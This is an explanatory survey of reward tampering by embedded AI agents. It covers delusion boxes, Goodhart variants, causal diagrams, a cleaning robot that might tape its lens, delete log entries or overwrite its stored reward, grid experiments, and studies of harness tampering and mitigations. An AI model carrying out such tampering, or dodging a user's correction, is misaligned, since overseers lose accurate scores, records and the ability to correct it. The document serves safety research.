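# An AI agent's own memory, logs and reward computation as things it can alter

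## An agent made of parts of its own world

An embedded agent is physically part of the world it acts on. An AI system running on a computer is one example. Its memory is stored on a disk, a processor computes its decisions, and a program on the same machine or a nearby one may compute the score that its designers want it to raise. These parts belong to the world, so the agent's actions can change them. With enough access to its machine, the system could edit its memory, the records of its conduct, the program that scores it and the numbers that determine how it behaves. Researchers in AI safety study these edits because a system that learns to get a high score can sometimes get one more easily by changing the scoring than by doing the task. They disagree about which edits count as changing the scoring.

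### The standard loop

Most theory about learning agents starts from a model in which an agent cannot alter its own memory, logs or reward computation. The model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. An agent and an environment exchange signals in discrete steps. At each step the agent receives the state of the environment and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent aims to collect as much total reward as it can over the long run, and the rule by which it picks actions is called its policy. In many tasks the agent never sees the full state, only an observation such as one camera image, so it has to keep a summary of what it has seen so far.

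*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, treats anything an agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensors therefore belong to the environment. The chapter also puts the reward computation there, even when it happens inside the robot's body, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may know exactly how its reward is computed, but it cannot change the computation at will.

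That "must" is a stipulation in the theory, but on a physical machine it becomes a claim about wiring and file permissions, which can be false. If a robot can write to the disk holding its reward program, the program is part of the agent under the rule about arbitrary change, yet it has to stay outside the agent because the reward must define the task. Designers can put the boundary in different places for different purposes under the chapter's approach, but no place satisfies both requirements here.

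Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that physical hardware, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, even when the reward is as abstract as the score in a board game. An agent that can act broadly enough could tamper with that hardware and assign itself a high score. They call this failure wireheading, though other authors differ on what the word covers. They also conclude that nobody can build a perfectly faithful implementation of an abstract objective, since some sequences of actions physically replace the objective.

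### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) name the two pictures in *Embedded Agency*. They call an agent dualistic if it stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels. Their example is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

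Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to steer. She has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate model of all of it. She can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. These properties depend on one another. Emmy can rebuild herself because she has parts, and because her environment is much larger than she is, it may contain copies of her, which would make it unclear what counts as her output. The lack of fixed channels is the most important of these properties for a machine that can edit its own files. Alexei can influence his game only through the controller, whereas Emmy can act through any physical route that exists, including routes that change Emmy herself.

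The purest dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal. It considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, so an environment that contains a second AIXI falls outside the class of environments the first one considers. Any analysis that assumes the true environment is in that class then no longer applies, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) formalize the usual objections to AIXI as a model of an embedded agent and prove that the failures occur, mainly for a variant that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts.

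### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A reward is usually a proxy, a quantity people optimise because it tracks something they care about but cannot measure directly. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office-cleaning robot. Normally, a robot that cleans more also uses more bleach, so a designer might reward it for the bleach it uses. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Goodhart's law is the general claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a remark to this effect about monetary policy in 1975.

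Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, write the true goal as G(s) and the metric as M(s), two functions that each assign a number to every possible state s of a system. A regulator cares about G and can act only on M. They distinguish four ways for the link to fail:

- Regressional: M equals G plus noise, so whoever picks the state with the highest M is partly picking lucky noise.
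- Extremal: strong optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds beyond its design limit.
- Causal: the regulator intervenes on the system and the intervention itself breaks the link between M and G, as when somebody carries an umbrella in order to make it rain.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the regulator's reliance on M.

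Tampering with the measurement has no agreed place in this scheme. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that it might be extremal, since typical plans leave the scoring alone while the plans with the very highest scores tend to interfere with it. It might also be causal, since the interference breaks an observed correlation between the score and the behaviour people wanted. They also suggest that it may be a fifth kind, "something all its own".

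There is a good case against adding a fifth kind of Goodhart effect. Manheim and Garrabrant already list "metric manipulation" as a form of causal Goodhart, in which someone sets the metric M directly and changes nothing else, as when a teacher changes students' grades. If the manipulator is an agent whom the regulator rewards according to M, they classify the case as adversarial and call it a cobra effect, after the story that a colonial bounty on dead cobras led people in India to breed them. A robot that tampers with its own reward fits that description well enough.

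Mateusz gives a more general reason in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*. The post describes a causal chain I → T → M, in which an intervention affects a target and a measure reports on that target, and it treats every Goodhart failure as somebody's mistake about the causal relations among the three. Nobody can alter a causal diagram by acting on the variables in it, so if an action seems to have broken the diagram, the diagram was incomplete. On this view, a robot that rewrites its reward program is another case of an incomplete diagram, because the designer left out the reward program. The mistake has to be the designer's, since the robot may have understood the causal relations perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant, however, hold that causal Goodhart requires no misunderstanding.

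The case for a separate kind depends on what M is. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, M is a fixed function and only the state changes. Changing one grade by hand changes a value, but changing the marking scheme changes the function itself, which a dualistic agent cannot do. For an embedded agent, the marking scheme is a file that is part of s. One can still treat M as fixed by defining M(s) as "whatever the program on the disk outputs in state s". That redefinition is legitimate, but it hides a difference that matters to whoever has to repair the damage, because a wrong scoring rule keeps producing wrong scores even after they discard the existing ones.

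Two recent classifications come close to this distinction but don't match it exactly. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) separate a "Goodhart regime", in which an agent shifts effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation covers, from a "Campbell regime", in which it puts effort into degrading the evaluation. Their theorems concern the fixed evaluation. For the Campbell regime, they conjecture that above some capability threshold, an agent earns more from an extra unit of effort by degrading the evaluation than by doing the work. Degrading here means producing outputs that evaluators find hard to assess. It expressly excludes editing the evaluator's code, which an agent with disk access might be able to do. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) puts tampering in its own class, "environment-level" reward hacking, but the class is broad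 enough to include rewritten tests, exploits of logging systems, camera-angle tricks and edits to the reward.

### World, measurement and measurer

Three labels allow finer sorting. The world is the situation the task is about. The measurement is the data or score that describes it. The measurer is the mechanism that turns data into a score or judgement. In a school exam, the world is what the pupils know, the measurement is their answers and marks, and the measurer is the examiner with the marking scheme.

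*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar division for AI agents. It calls everything that produces an agent's reward the reward process. This includes the sensors, the implemented reward function (the program or learned model that computes the reward) and any means by which a user updates that function. The observed reward is the number the agent receives, and the intended reward is the number that would encourage the task its designer had in mind. Pouring away bleach makes the two differ but leaves the reward process untouched, so the paper classes it as gaming and sets it aside. The paper defines tampering as improper influence on the reward process itself and distinguishes two types. Reward-input tampering corrupts the information that the reward function receives about the world, which corresponds roughly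 to an attack on the measurement. Reward-function tampering corrupts the function, which corresponds roughly to an attack on the measurer.

In this version of the example, the cleaning robot looks after one room. Its camera takes a picture every minute. A learned reward model, a neural network that engineers trained on people's ratings of photographs, uses the picture to estimate how clean the room is. A short reward program subtracts a small penalty for electricity use from the estimate and saves the result in a file as the stored reward. A training routine reads that file and adjusts the robot's network weights, the numbers that determine its policy. The robot also keeps working notes, which it reads before each decision because the camera covers only one corner at a time, and an activity log, which the building's manager reads on Fridays. All of these files, programs and weights are on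 one disk that the robot can write to.

Here are seven things the robot might do.

1. Clean the floor.
2. Tape a picture of a clean room over the lens.
3. Write "room clean" in its notes.
4. Delete an entry from the activity log.
5. Overwrite the stored reward with a higher number.
6. Retrain the reward model on a new set of ratings.
7. Alter its own network weights.

Cleaning the floor changes the world, and the score rises because the room is cleaner. Taping a picture over the lens changes the measurement and leaves the floor dirty, much like the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent choose its own observations. Few people would dispute these labels, although taping the lens is also a physical change to the world and counts as a change to the measurement only because the task is about the floor.

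The remaining five acts are physically alike, since each changes some bytes on a disk. The label for each act therefore has to come from the role those bytes play, and the same bytes may play several roles.

The robot reads the note as evidence about the corners it cannot see, so the note is a measurement for the robot. It also affects what the robot does next, because a robot that reads in its notes that the room is clean may stop cleaning. The note is not part of the measurement that produces the reward, since the reward program never reads it. If the robot has in fact just cleaned the room, the same note is ordinary record-keeping.

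The log records what the robot did rather than the state of the floor. If the manager wants only a clean floor, a missing entry affects neither the world nor the score. If the manager also wants an accurate record of which rooms the robot entered, the record is part of what the task is about, and deleting an entry damages the world in the defined sense. If the manager uses the log to decide when to correct the reward model, the log is also an input to the measurer.

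Everitt and colleagues classify tampering with a reward program's output, such as overwriting the stored reward, as reward-function tampering, together with edits to the program's source code. They separate tampering with what goes into the function from tampering with anything after that. The three labels divide the cases at a different point. Overwriting the stored reward looks like a clear attack on the measurement, because it changes a number but not the program that computes it, and the program will save a correct number again a minute later.

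Retraining the reward model almost certainly changes the system that measures the agent, but it may not be tampering, because engineers retrain reward models on purpose to bring them closer to what people want. Everitt and colleagues ask whether the agent has made a condition fail that the user was relying on, such as the agent leaving the feedback alone. This test depends on the user's assumptions rather than on what changed on the disk, and the user may never have written those assumptions down.

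The robot's weights are the hardest part to classify. They determine what the robot does, so altering them changes the world later through its actions, but they are not the floor, a report about the floor, or the computation of the score. The training routine also alters them constantly by design. Because of difficulties like these, researchers have proposed several competing tests for classifying an edit.

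### How to read a causal diagram

Much of the formal work on these edits uses causal influence diagrams, in which the modeller must state which variables can affect which. Everitt and colleagues set out the conventions. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are what it tries to maximise (here the reward), and circles are all other variables. A solid arrow means one variable can influence another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision. Arrows never form a loop, so each variable has a separate copy for every time step.

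For the robot as its designer imagines it, the room in state S₁ produces a camera image O₁, and a dotted arrow leads from O₁ to the first action, A₁. The rest of the step is a chain of solid arrows:

A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂

The action affects the room, the room affects the next image, and the image affects the reward. To represent taping the lens, the diagram needs another arrow, from A₁ to O₂, so that the action can affect the image, and therefore the reward, without going through the room. To represent rewriting the reward program, it needs a new circle for the program, with an arrow into it from A₁ and an arrow out of it to R₂.

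The diagrams can show that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn raises its observed reward. Arrows carry influence in one direction, so an agent can have such a goal for a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path from one of its decisions to a reward. In the designer's chain, the reward program lies on no such path, so a reward-maximising robot has no reason to alter it. With the extra arrows, the robot may have a reason, but it need not, because an arrow means only that one variable could influence another, not that it does. Ruling out an incentive also requires a complete diagram. If the designer forgets that the agent has a certain write permission, the diagram will lack an arrow and may wrongly rule out an incentive.

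A second rule applies to the robot's notes. If a variable can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative about something else. The notes meet this condition as long as the reward program never reads them, so a robot that plans well for reward would gain nothing by writing "room clean" in them when the room is dirty. If the reward program does read the notes, perhaps to save on camera images, they can also affect the reward without changing what the robot does, and the same false sentence could increase it.

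The weights are harder to draw. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can freely select its actions, and they draw each selection as a square. In the actual robot, the weights select the actions. Suppose the weights get their own circle, with an arrow into it from A₁ and an arrow from it to the next action. The next action then follows from a circle that an earlier action has changed, so it is no longer the free choice that a square represents. Such a diagram can put the camera, the notes and the reward program inside the world, but whatever makes the choice in each square is still outside it, as Alexei is.

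## Sensors and other inputs to the reward

The cleaning robot takes control of what it observes by taping a picture over its lens. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave a general model of such acts and asked which kinds of agent would commit them.

### The delusion box

Their model divides the world into an inner environment, where ordinary events happen, and a delusion box that sits between this environment and the agent. Each action has two parts. One is an ordinary action, such as a movement, which goes to the inner environment and produces a true observation. The other is a program, d, which the agent writes itself. The box runs d on the true observation and passes the result to the agent:

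received observation = d(true observation)

At the start, d copies its input, so the agent's observations are accurate. Later the agent can send a program that outputs whatever the agent chooses, and the inner environment has no access to that program. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists and has to discover it by exploring.

A reward-maximising agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each observation, along with other information. The obvious program changes the reward to 1 and leaves the other information unchanged. Whether this increases the agent's expected reward depends on P, the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and on r, the average reward it expects to earn without using the box.

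Ring and Orseau compare a low estimate of the value of using the box with a high estimate of the value of abstaining. An agent that uses the box gets 1 per step if the box exists, and they count its reward as 0 if it doesn't:

value of using the box > P × 1 = P

An agent that abstains gets r if the box exists. If it doesn't, they credit the agent with the maximum reward:

value of abstaining < P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

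Using the box is therefore certainly better once P > 1 − P(1 − r). Collecting the terms in P gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r)

With r = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, so an agent that earns half the possible reward honestly will use the box once it is about two-thirds confident that the box exists. With r = 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91. Earning more reward honestly delays the switch, but the threshold stays below 1 as long as r does, so an agent that becomes confident enough will always switch.

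The agent may well switch much earlier, because both estimates are biased against the box. If sending the program doesn't reduce the agent's reward when there is no box to run it, any P above zero is enough to make the agent switch.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that these arguments are not complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau write them formally. He also notes that the arguments do not depend on how the agent calculates its probabilities, so they apply well beyond AIXI. Ring and Orseau do assume that the agent has already explored enough to make P as high as the argument needs, and an agent that never comes across the box has no reason to use it.

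*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis that simulates agents related to AIXI in a web browser, includes a simple version of the problem. An agent searches a grid for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets it alter its sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it explores normally until the second tile is within six steps, then abandons the search and heads straight for that tile. Every action then earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. This is more of an illustration than a test, since no unaltered reward in the grid comes close to 10¹⁶.

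### Agents that want something other than reward

Ring and Orseau also consider a goal-seeking agent, which gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations satisfy a fixed condition. Each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose honest work would satisfy the condition in ten steps, and a string of three fake observations would also satisfy it. Working is then worth at most 2⁻¹⁰ and faking at least P × 2⁻³, so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. This threshold would be higher for an agent that discounted delay less steeply.

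A prediction-seeking agent gets utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It does best by programming the box to output something trivial, such as the same image forever, because it might mispredict real observations.

Both of these agents stop receiving accurate information about the world, since the faked inputs have to replace the real ones. The reward-maximiser can fake only its reward and keep receiving accurate information about everything else. It has little use for that information unless something in the world threatens the arrangement, such as an event that could overwrite the agent's code.

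The knowledge-seeking agent is different because the box does not help it. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the probability it originally gave to the history h that it ends up observing. It does best with a history it thought improbable, because such a history rules out many of the worlds it had considered possible. Every world that contains a box would give the same output for the same program, so the agent cannot use that output to work out which of those worlds it is in. For that it needs observations from the inner environment. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explains that the agent cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows whatever it would introduce.

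Ring and Orseau formally state only that an agent planning with full knowledge of the true environment will not use the box consistently. They expect a learning agent to behave the same way.

Random noise causes a more serious problem. Orseau concedes in the interview that the 2011 agent works properly only in deterministic worlds. In other worlds, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever, which he says could fairly count as self-delusion. Hibbard (2014) makes the underlying assumption explicit in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*: the agent may prefer real observations if programs in the box cannot generate random ones and the agent cannot predict the world. If d can generate random observations, the agent can use it to produce the same kind of noise for itself.

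The remedy is to value information instead of surprise. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes entropy-seeking agents, which look for unpredictable observations, from information-seeking agents, which look for observations that change their beliefs about which world they are in. The result of a coin toss is unpredictable, but an agent learns nothing from it about the world beyond the coin. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) define an information-seeking agent for worlds that involve chance and show that it does not treat noise as information.

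The simulations in *AIXIjs* support this. In a grid with a source of random observations next to the starting point, two entropy-seeking agents stayed to watch it, while an information-seeking agent explored normally. In another grid, where the only lasting randomness came from the reward dispenser, the information-seeking agent had explored nearly 99% of the grid after 200 steps, compared with about 87% and 73% for the entropy-seeking agents.

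A cleaning robot that seeks only information has a reason to inspect the dirt on a floor but no reason to remove it. Hibbard objects more generally that the knowledge-seeker's utility function is too specialised to be a remedy for agents that people build to do other things.

### Reward-input tampering

An agent with a practical task needs a reward function, and its designer has to assume something about how that function's inputs relate to the task. Everitt and colleagues define reward-input tampering in terms of this assumption. They write the observation that the reward function receives as

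O = O(S; θ)

S contains the features of the world that matter for the task, and θ describes how they appear in the observation. For the cleaning robot, S includes the dirt on the floor, and θ includes where the camera points and what is in front of the lens. The agent tampers with the input if it pushes θ outside the range the designer intended. In a causal diagram, θ has its own circle, and the worrying path is A₁ → θ₂ → O₂ → R₂.

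The intended range allows for harmless changes to θ. When the robot turns its head, the relation between floor and image changes, because the same dirty floor now produces a different image. But the designer expected the robot to look around, and presumably trained the reward model on images from many angles, so turning the head is allowed.

The definition of tampering is restricted to task-relevant features because a definition based on the camera's relation to the entire physical state of the room, though it sounds more objective, would miss the taped-up picture. The picture is part of that physical state, and the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. The only thing that has gone wrong is the relation between the image and the floor, which is the feature relevant to the task.

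Everitt and colleagues suggest a loose way to define this relation, which is to ask what would happen to the observation if somebody intervened on a relevant feature a moment earlier. If someone spills coffee in front of the robot, the next image changes when the lens is clear and stays the same when a picture covers it. This test isn't sufficient, because a robot that has turned to face the wall will also miss the coffee, and only the designer's intentions make that acceptable.

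Those intentions may be vague. Suppose the robot stays permanently in front of the one clean corner. If the designer allowed it to look in any direction, θ is still within its range and the robot hasn't tampered with anything. The fault is in the reward function, which gives reward for a single clean corner. By Everitt and colleagues' definitions this is gaming, like pouring away the bleach.

A reward function is also easier to check than its inputs. An engineer can feed a reward program any image and see what number comes out. To check how the images depend on the floor, the engineer has to put actual floors, lamps and lenses into different states, which is much slower and can never cover every case.

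The definition fits the delusion box only if the reward is computed after the box has altered the observations. Everitt and colleagues imagine an AI that builds a box around itself and its reward function, which feeds the function false data. In Ring and Orseau's version, the reward-maximiser receives a finished reward as part of its observation, and d overwrites it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, model this kind of interference as a function that maps the reward the agent would have received to the one it does receive, for example by always returning 1. Under Everitt and colleagues' later scheme, changing the reward function's output is reward-function tampering. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker judges success from the observations that come out of the box, so for that agent the box does corrupt an input.

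### Who else uses the sensor

When an agent and its reward function share their observations, false observations can raise the reward directly but may also lead the agent into worse decisions. For example, a robot that covers its camera can no longer see where it is going, so it has a reason to leave the lens clear if it must still reach its charger to keep collecting reward. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the incentive to tamper is somewhat weaker with shared observations than when the reward function has its own sensors.

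Sharing the camera gives less protection the more finely the agent can edit the image. A picture over the whole lens blinds the robot, but a program that changes only the patches of the image showing dirt might barely affect its sight. Ring and Orseau's reward-maximiser is the extreme case, since it can alter the reward and keep all other information. Sharing also stops helping if the robot no longer needs to see, for example because it expects the picture to bring in full reward indefinitely without further action.

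Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested agents in Camera Dropbox, a small grid game in which the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for a box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera pointed at the hole ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent works from the layout of the board and does not need the camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to push a block in front of the camera and then put two boxes in the hole. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the project's released data that an ordinary learner had a final reward-hacking rate of 91.5%.

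However, the camera in this game determines when the agent must stop earning points and doesn't award them. Blocking it is input tampering only if the stopping rule counts as part of the reward process. That seems reasonable, since the rule limits how much reward the agent can collect.

Farquhar and colleagues propose training the agent to maximise only the reward for its current step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. Moving the block in front of the camera brings no reward by itself, and an overseer who sees no good in it will not approve, so the agent has no reason to learn it. In the released data, the hacking rate fell to zero and the agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time. But the overseer's estimates in that experiment came from a known good solution. When Heath used a learned judge instead, the best run showed no hacking but did the intended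 task only 11.9% of the time, after far less training than in the original experiment. The method also works only on schemes that need several steps. It would not stop a robot that could cover its lens in a single action and be rewarded immediately.

### Filtering experience

Another approach leaves the sensor exposed and tries to keep the agent from learning to exploit it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, using several settings that included a game about watering tomatoes. The game contains a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato, an effect very similar to putting a picture over a camera lens. A standard learner exploits the bucket and neglects the plants.

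The method checks each new experience whose reward differs noticeably from what the agent expected. It simulates further training with and without the experience, then scores the two resulting policies using the agent's current reward estimates. The agent discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In the tomato game, an agent using this method did about as well as one trained on the true number of watered tomatoes.

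The researchers gave the agent considerable help. They first trained it in a version of the game without the bucket, so it began with sound estimates. They also gave it a model of the game without the bucket's illusion to use when scoring policies. Otherwise, a simulated trip to the bucket would presumably have shown a field of watered tomatoes and scored well. A designer who can supply a model of the world free of such illusions has already dealt with a large part of the problem.

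In the experiments with simulated walking and running robots, the researchers added false bonuses to represent a saturated motion sensor and a failing optical one. The filter needed less help at the start in these experiments, since data from random movements, which rarely trigger such faults, were enough. The standard learner pursued the bonuses, while the filtered learner performed about as well as one trained without them.

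### Rewarding the whole history

A reward function whose only input is the latest image cannot distinguish a clean floor from a good picture of one. Information about how the image was produced might help. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider history-based rewards, which depend on every action and observation so far.

They illustrate the idea with a grid in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in the latest view of the goal area. By visiting a special tile, the agent can stick a fake diamond onto part of its view, where it stays as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four tiles of its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. A history-based reward function can prevent this by giving reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and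 then stops, which is the best way to move the real diamond.

The same method works whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. The history shows whether the agent has followed that policy, so the function can give reward until the agent first departs from it. Tampering with the sensor would be a departure, so it would bring no reward. In a world with chance events or unknown features, such a policy will usually exist only if the observations carry some information about the task.

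The weakness of this reward function is that it contains the solution. A designer who knows exactly which moves to reward could program the robot to make them, without reinforcement learning. Designers want a function that rewards a finished job however the agent did it, so that the agent can find methods they had not thought of. For the cleaning robot, they might withhold reward whenever the image suddenly improves after the arm has moved towards the lens. That rule leaves the robot free to clean in its own way, but it covers only the trick they anticipated. A robot that projected an image of a clean floor from across the room would still receive the reward.

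Hibbard's alternative bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, which would at least replace a long history with a summary. Neither a history-based nor a belief-based reward is enough to protect the reward function itself. Even if a history-based function takes a perfect record of the agent's misconduct as input, it cannot lower the agent's reward once the agent has replaced it with another function.

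## The reward program and the stored reward value

The cleaning robot can raise its reward by editing the disk, either writing a higher number into the file that stores the reward or rewriting the program that computes it. Everitt and colleagues classify both edits as reward-function tampering, but the two cause different kinds of damage.

To keep its scores false, the robot has to overwrite the stored number every minute but rewrite the reward program only once. If the camera images still exist, an engineer can recover an overwritten number by running the program on them again. If the robot rewrote the program, the engineer has to restore it first and then recompute every score since the change. In both cases, the training routine may already have used the false numbers to adjust the robot's weights, and correcting the reward file doesn't reverse those adjustments.

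*Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short online post, reserves "reward function tampering" for changes to the function. It uses "wireheading" for direct tampering with the signal that enters the learning algorithm, such as setting the register (a small piece of memory) that holds the reward. Amodei and colleagues use "wireheading" more broadly. The post adds that changing an agent's reward function is not the same as changing its goal, because training may have given the agent some other goal.

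Some edits fall between changing the reward program and changing the stored value. The robot could add a line to the reward program that replaces the finished score with 100 just before saving it. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) describe a similar case in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, which studies agents that repeatedly rewrite their own harness, the code around a language model that runs it on tasks, scores the results and keeps records. In their example, two changed lines replace a measured accuracy with 1.0, a perfect score, just before the harness saves it. They class this as a fault in recording, because the harness measured the accuracy correctly but stored a different value. The agent edited a program, but only the part that handles the finished number. So it is more useful to ask where the false value enters than whether the changed bytes are code or data.

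### A reward function the agent can change

Everitt and colleagues model these edits by extending the Markov decision process, or MDP, which is the standard formal version of the loop between agent and environment. In an MDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and a fixed rule assigns a reward to each state. The extension lets that rule change. The observed reward at step t is

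Rₜ = R(Sₜ; θₜ)

Sₜ is the state of the world, and θₜ here stands for the settings of the reward function rather than those of the camera. The intended reward applies the settings the designer had in mind, θ*, to the same state:

Rₜ* = R(Sₜ; θ*)

A probability rule describes how the settings change from one step to the next:

P(θₜ₊₁ | θₜ, θ*, Sₜ, Aₜ)

The rule includes the action Aₜ because the agent may edit the settings, and the intended settings θ* because the user may correct the current ones. One rule has to cover both, since the agent can also cause or prevent a correction, for example by going to the user or staying away.

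An action can now raise the next reward by two routes:

Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Rₜ₊₁

Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Rₜ₊₁

The user cares about the state and rarely about the settings for their own sake, so the designer wants the agent to earn reward by changing the state, S. An agent that maximises observed reward will use whatever combination of routes yields the most reward. Everitt and colleagues conclude that it may therefore have an instrumental goal to tamper, except when the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward and the agent has nothing to gain.

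The model has no separate variable for the stored reward value, so it must represent an overwritten value of 100 as settings that make the reward function return 100 in every state. These settings represent a single overwrite if they return to normal one step later, and a rewritten program if they stay changed.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the model with a small grid that contains one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent pushes objects by walking into them. Its task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to the goal area. The observed reward at each step is

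Rₜ = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each setting is either +1 or −1. The designer intends +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the reward function starts with these signs reversed. If the agent visits the tile where the user stands, the user corrects both settings. Each setting also has its own tile, and the agent flips the setting's sign by stepping on that tile.

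Three strategies give the following rewards per step once the objects are in place:

| Strategy | θ_diamond | θ_rock | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, then deliver only the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user and deliver only the two rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Make both settings +1 and deliver everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

In the last row, the observed reward is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, while the intended reward is 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1. An optimal reward-maximising agent reaches this result with only one flip. If it has avoided the user, it flips the diamond setting. If it has accepted the user's correction, it flips the rock setting afterwards, so the correction gives no lasting protection.

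Everitt and colleagues count avoiding the user as tampering, even though the agent never changes a setting, because the user was relying on the agent to come past and receive the correction. This strategy also has the worst result for the user, although another strategy earns more observed reward. The amount an agent gains by tampering is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does.

Tampering takes time, which matters because the reward arrives at every step. Suppose an honest agent would have the diamond in place for the last n steps of a run, and the tampering agent needs T more steps to flip a setting and push the rocks. Ignoring anything earned on the way, the honest agent collects n and the tampering agent collects 3(n − T). Tampering pays when 3(n − T) > n, or

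n > 1.5 × T

If tampering takes ten extra steps, it earns more reward than honest behavior whenever the honest agent would have collected reward for more than 15 steps. The incentive to tamper may therefore not show up in short runs.

The two edits also have different effects on the world in the grid example. If the agent could fix the observed reward at 3, it would have no reason to move anything, and the intended reward would be 0. If it changes the settings instead, it has a reason to push rocks into the goal area, which makes the intended reward −1. A partly rewritten reward function can therefore be worse for the user than an observed reward fixed at its maximum, because the agent keeps acting on the wrong reward function. An agent that judged future states by its current settings would not have this reason to flip them, though it might still avoid the user.

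### Why an MDP alone cannot identify tampering

Everitt and colleagues remark that reward-function tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP". To see why, let the state X be the whole grid, including the two settings tiles and their current signs. The reward is then a fixed function of X, and the example becomes an ordinary MDP. Stepping on a settings tile is a move like any other in this MDP, and an agent that flips a setting and delivers everything has found the best possible solution.

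The same grid could describe a trading game in which two switches determine the price of each good, and a skilled player sets the switches before making deliveries. Nobody would call flipping those switches tampering, even though the states, moves and rewards would be identical.

To call it tampering, the designer must also specify which part of the state counts as the implemented reward function and which conditions the user relies on. Here, those conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user or visit the settings tiles.

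A monitor that sees only states, actions and rewards therefore cannot detect tampering. Two people could also agree on everything that happened in a run and disagree about whether the agent tampered. In many practical cases the designer can easily supply the missing information, because the scoring code is in a known file that the agent has no legitimate reason to edit. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) check whether such a file, the evaluation script, has changed, and compare its score with one from a trusted copy. If the scores differ but they find no edited script and no misuse of test data, they call the result inconclusive.

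Self-improving agents are harder to judge because their designers want them to edit the harness. For these agents, Wang and colleagues ask whether an edit breaks an obligation, such as keeping a stored value consistent with the result it represents, but someone still has to decide what the obligations are.

### Do trained agents seek reward?

The argument so far assumes that the agent maximises its observed reward. Alex Turner disputes this for most trained systems in the essay "Reward is not the optimization target". On his account, reward is a number that the training routine uses to adjust a network, strengthening whatever computations led to the reward. If the cleaning robot gets reward after noticing dirt and driving towards it, training strengthens the noticing and the driving. The robot may later learn that writing to a reward file would raise the number, but it has no motive to do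 so unless earlier training has produced one. Selecting policies for high reward also need not produce policies that seek reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and most people do not make that their chief aim.

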